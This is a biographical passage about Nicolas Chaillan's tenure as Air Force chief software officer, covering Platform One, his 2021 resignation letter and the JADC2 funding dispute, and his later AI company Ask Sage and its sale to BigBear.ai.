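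He also said that Platform One had saved more than 100 years of planned programme time. This must be an estimate, since nobody can observe how long the programmes would have taken without it, and he did not explain how he calculated it. He thought building an environment took a year, so if all 43 offices had avoided that work, they would have saved 43 years. A total above 100 would require each office to save more than two years, or many more programmes to be counted. The programmes also run at the same time, so even if the total were correct, it would not mean that any one weapon arrived decades early.

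Chaillan told Nextgov in October 2021 that a dozen agencies outside the Pentagon and five other countries were adopting Platform One. He did not name the countries, but the claim about agencies is easier to check because the Department of Veterans Affairs had set up its own Platform One in March 2021.

In April 2023, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed software reform across the Pentagon, checking its progress on 17 recommendations from two advisory boards. The department had fully carried out four and partly carried out the other 13. For example, it had improved training but had not yet created a dedicated corps of software developers. Officials replied that they had met the intent of the recommendations and that some of the remaining steps were impractical or out of date.

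A July 2024 GAO report covered 21 of the department's information technology programmes. Thirteen reported cost increases, with a median of $163.3 million, and seven reported delays, with a median of two years. All ten business programmes that were then writing software said they used Agile methods, so adopting the method did not guarantee good results. In July 2026, GAO again found that software had contributed to delays, this time on the T-7 training jet, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). These findings make it hard to argue that Chaillan's methods had sped up the Pentagon as a whole, although they do not measure Platform One and he had left years earlier.

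### Platform One in 2025 and 2026

Platform One is still running. Iron Bank began serving systems at the secret level in 2023. The goal was to reach top secret by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, but in February 2025 Platform One would not confirm to GovCIO Media & Research that this had happened. The outlet also reported, without giving figures, that Platform One gave the F-35 fighter programme a faster and cheaper way to deliver updates.

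In 2025 George Lamb, who directs the department's cloud and software modernisation, called Platform One "the best example" of its work in this field (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026). He is responsible for promoting such work, so his praise is not independent. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for more commercial suppliers for the platform, according to SamSearch's *Air Force invites vendors to collaborate on DevSecOps initiative*, which summarises a federal contract notice.

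The slow approvals that Platform One was meant to fix persist elsewhere. Wills (2026) wrote in an Army news story, *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, that critical applications could still wait months for security approval. Army Cyber Command had built its own DevSecOps platform to cut the wait to a couple of hours.

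## The resignation of September 2021 and what followed

### The letter

Chaillan announced his resignation on Thursday 2 September 2021 in a LinkedIn post titled "It is time to say Goodbye!" Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021) dates the post to 7 September, but the trade press had covered it five days earlier. He also wrote a resignation memo, and the passages quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* (2021) match the post almost word for word. Federal News Network's *In goodbye message, Chaillan unloads his frustrations over DoD’s technology culture, processes* contains the longest published extracts from the post.

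His superiors had heard much of it before. Shortly before he quit, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that leaving security until late would be "almost criminal" in some programmes (*Air Force Leadership Needs to ‘Walk the Walk’ in Baking Security*).

Chaillan wrote that his office had "no billet" (permanent post) "and no funding, this year and the next". He had to find money "out-of-hide", from budgets meant for other work, and described the effort as exhausting. This complaint was about his own office, though he thought leaders should also fund Platform One properly.

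Chaillan asked the department to stop putting majors and lieutenant colonels in charge of zero trust, cloud services or identity systems for up to four million users when they had never worked in the field. He wrote that nobody would put an untrained pilot in a cockpit. He praised the officers' devotion but said they did not know what to do first. He later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that contractors can end up making the key decisions if such a leader delegates the technical questions.

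Experience seems to have mattered more to him than rank, since a lieutenant colonel ran Platform One. His claims about what an expert could achieve were less convincing. He wrote that he could have fixed the department's shared IT in six months "if empowered", yet later that month he told the magazine that even skilled people struggle with Pentagon projects because the organisation is so large and complex.

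According to The Stack (2021), a technology news site, Chaillan wrote that leaders had repeatedly refused to require DevSecOps, even for new custom software. He called it "borderline criminal" not to do so, because late security checks waste money and leave systems open to attack. His complaint is hard to reconcile with his 2020 claim that standard containers and Kubernetes were already mandatory. The department may have required those tools only of teams that had already chosen DevSecOps.

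A mandate might also have achieved less than he hoped. It could easily have led more programmes to adopt the vocabulary of Agile while still following the waterfall method, a practice he complained about as "water-agile-fall".

Chaillan wrote that the department had 100,000 software developers and almost no shared code repositories. He accepted that two teams might sometimes have good reason to build the same thing, but he blamed most of the duplication on egos and on senior officials' "thirst for power". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he had also warned, at a lunch before he resigned, that the Space Force was starting to drift away from the Air Force. The published extracts contain no evidence about anyone's motives, but the duplication was real, and the Army was still building its own DevSecOps platform years later. Chaillan admitted that the failure to merge teams was partly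 his fault, but said he had tried harder than most of the others combined.

Chaillan wanted to be more present for his children, according to Defense One's *US Air Force’s First Software Chief Steps Down*. He told Nextgov that he had no children when he took the job and three when he left. But he felt guilty about leaving, because he thought his children would grow up in a world where China had the advantage. He planned to rest first and eventually join some company boards.

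The letter also listed successes, including more than 800 approved containers and standing agreements that let programmes buy DevSecOps services faster. Chaillan asked the department to "empower" Lauren Knausenberger, the Air Force's chief information officer, who he said was as stuck as he was on basics such as connectivity and cloud services.

### The JADC2 money

Chaillan cited the failure of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) as "one of the main reasons" for leaving. JADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network, so that, for example, an Army battery could fire at a target that an Air Force plane had found. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked him to be the project's chief software officer. He worked part-time with the Joint Staff's communications and computer directorate, J-6, according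 to FedScoop.

Only Chaillan has publicly described what happened next. The Joint Staff wanted a minimum viable product, the smallest working version that users can try, within four months. Until then, he wrote, it had little to show except documents and each service's separate projects. Johnson reported for MeriTalk that the product was to be a data fabric, which is software that lets people find and use data held in many different systems.

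Chaillan talked publicly about the assignment and later said he had put his reputation on the line. He drew up a scope of work based on requests from the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. He had just started the work when the Joint Staff told him there was no money for it in fiscal year 2022, which would begin that October. He said it needed $20 million, which he called "a rounding error for the Department".

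He was right that $20 million was a small sum for the Pentagon, about 0.003 per cent of an annual budget of more than $700 billion. The Air Force alone had requested $204 million that year for its own contribution to JADC2. But the Joint Staff could not spend the Air Force's money and had little of its own for such projects. Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall, the Marine who headed J-6, later said that the Joint Staff sets requirements but lacks the "power of the purse", according to Breaking Defense (2022). That power lay with a senior Pentagon committee, which he said was now working more closely with the Joint Staff. The people who asked Chaillan for a product in four months probably could not pay for it themselves. If so, bad faith is not needed to explain the reversal, though they could have checked the funding before he started.

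Crall had been much more optimistic two weeks before the letter. He told a conference on 19 August that the first phase of JADC2 delivery had "already begun", according to AFCEA's *DoD to Deliver Initial JADC2 in Coming Months* (2021). The minimum viable product would include zero-trust security, identity checks, data transport and a common software platform, and Central Command might receive it in fiscal year 2022. Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, wanted it delivered in less than six months.

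The platform Crall described would have a library of containers, shared code repositories, DevSecOps and a "continuous ATO cycle". In a list of software tools, ATO almost certainly meant authority to operate, though AFCEA took it to mean an air tasking order, the daily schedule of military flights. Crall's platform therefore looked a lot like Platform One. He said there was no need to build everything from scratch, because officials had already found systems that could do much of the job.

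The Joint Staff may therefore still have wanted a minimum viable product but decided to assemble it from existing systems, which left Chaillan's version without the $20 million. Or Crall may have been describing the work Chaillan had started, before anyone confirmed that the money was missing. The first explanation fits Crall's remarks better. Neither he nor anyone else at the Joint Staff appears to have publicly answered this point in the letter.

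Delivery took much longer than either general suggested. In March 2022 Breaking Defense still described the first products as forthcoming, and by one count seven were now planned. The Pentagon announced a minimum viable version in early 2024. By then it had added "combined" to the project's name to signal that allies would take part. According to AFCEA's *CJADC2 Works But Consistent Funding Needed*, Radha Iyengar Plumb, a senior acquisition official, said that the project worked but needed steadier funding because it did not fit neatly into budget categories. Her remarks support Chaillan's complaint about money, though they don't show that his $20 million would have produced anything in four months.

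### The official response

The Air Force accepted the resignation on the day of the post. C4ISRNET reported that the Air Force and Knausenberger's office both declined to comment on the criticisms. Chaillan's last day was to be 2 October.

Senior officials were polite about him in public. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told reporters on 20 September that he had spoken to Chaillan, who had raised many of the same points while in office. The next day Darlene Costello, the acting head of Air Force acquisition, said her staff took all his recommendations seriously and were looking at who should run highly technical programmes, within the limits of a small pool of talent. Air & Space Forces Magazine put this a little more strongly, reporting that the service was considering whether officers without technical skills should keep running such programmes.

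Lt. Gen. Duke Richardson, the senior military officer in Air Force acquisition, did not think there was much to fix. He said the people in charge of these projects were "pretty darn astute" and that the Air Force would always appoint qualified ones. He also doubted that Chaillan had raised anything new. When the magazine told Chaillan about Costello's remarks, he replied that officials were "saying the right things" and that it remained to be seen whether they would act.

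The Air Force appears never to have announced a result. Any change in staffing was probably modest, since the Pentagon still had no dedicated corps of software developers when GAO reviewed its reforms in 2023. DevSecOps fared better. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push*, the Pentagon's chief software officer, Rob Vietmeyer, discusses a plan centred on DevSecOps and welcomes senior leaders' support. That is much of what Chaillan had asked for, although a plan is weaker than the mandate he wanted.

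Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised the resignation on 5 October, when the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Andrew Hunter, the nominee to run Air Force acquisition. Rounds said that Chaillan's departure had highlighted frustration over the lack of investment in joint command and control (JADC2) and the difficulty of keeping talented people, and he asked what Hunter would do about it. Hunter promised to find out which experimental buying methods worked and to train staff to use them, according to Defense One's *Software reform tops Air Force acquisition nom's priorities* (2021). He also wanted software upgrades to take "weeks and months, not years". Defense One reported no commitment from him on JADC2 funding.

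Kendall also met Chaillan. An Air Force spokesman told The Washington Times (2021) that the two had discussed Chaillan's recommendations and "left open the potential" for further talks. Chaillan said that he had agreed to work as an unpaid consultant after Kendall contacted him. The spokesman did not mention a consulting role, so the arrangement may have been only an understanding between the two men. Chaillan told Nextgov that a few people at the Pentagon had accused him of creating security problems with his public comments, an accusation he denied.

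He had recommended a replacement, but the Air Force had named nobody by mid-October and does not seem to have announced a permanent successor afterwards. The Stack had asked in a photo caption whether he was the Air Force's "first (and last?)" chief software officer. The title continued at the Department of Defense level, where Jason Weiss became chief software officer that autumn and Vietmeyer later held the post.

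### China and artificial intelligence

In October 2021 Chaillan turned his attention from the Pentagon's software to China, and his message changed within days. He told the Financial Times that the contest over artificial intelligence was already over, but on 11 October he told The Washington Times that "we have not lost the war". Three days later he said on Fox News that he had not resigned to admit defeat. These later statements are probably closer to what he meant, because the urgent reforms he was calling for would be pointless if the contest were lost. He wanted fewer studies and faster delivery, and complained, without giving a source, that 50 to 60 per cent of the military's AI money went on ethics. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, was less pessimistic because much of the American investment in new technology came from private companies. He found the idea of the military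 leading AI research "sort of laughable", though he wanted the armed forces to use more of the technology and the government to spend more on it. In December 2026 the strongest public AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. That fits Waldo's view better than Chaillan's remark to the Financial Times, but it does not measure how well either country's military uses AI, which was much of Chaillan's concern.

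### Ask Sage and BigBear.ai

Chaillan told Nextgov that he was considering work in the commercial space industry and might return to government "under the right conditions". Instead, he joined Exovera's advisory board in 2022, was chief technology officer of his own firm, Prevent Breach, in 2023, and by 2024 was running a new company, Ask Sage.

Ask Sage sells government agencies and other organisations with sensitive data access to generative AI, which writes text and code on request. Customers can choose among models from several developers. CyberScoop reported that the service holds FedRAMP High accreditation, a top-level federal certification for cloud security. BigBear.ai, which bought Ask Sage, said it had more than 100,000 users in 16,000 government teams, as well as hundreds of commercial customers, according to Virginia Business.

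BigBear.ai is a Virginia contractor that sells AI for national security and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It announced its purchase of Ask Sage in November 2025 and completed it on 31 December. The price was $250 million in cash, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Ask Sage. Nearly 30 employees moved to BigBear.ai, so the price came to more than $8 million per employee. The sale is much better documented than those of Chaillan's earlier companies, since the buyer, price and closing date are all public, but his share of the money is not.

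Twenty-nine days after the deal was announced, and before it closed, the Pentagon launched its own AI service for military staff, GenAI.mil, as a free competitor to Ask Sage, according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. The Pentagon later said it would add ChatGPT and Grok, which weakened one of Ask Sage's selling points, its choice of models. Chaillan called the move "stupid, wasteful and moronic" on LinkedIn. Neither source was neutral, since Chaillan was BigBear.ai's new chief technology officer and Hunterbrook's publisher was betting against the company's shares. Ask Sage also had customers outside the military, for whom GenAI.mil was no substitute.

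Chaillan held the new post for about two months. In early March 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that he was stepping down to focus on his family and would stay on as an adviser, according to GovCon Wire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai’s Strong Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report* (2026). The article attributes the post to a "former Customs and Border Protection commissioner", which describes BigBear.ai's chief executive, Kevin McAleenan, but from context it almost certainly means Chaillan. McAleenan told investors on 2 March that Chaillan was stepping down for personal reasons and would give technical advice to provide continuity for Ask Sage's customers, MarketBeat reported.
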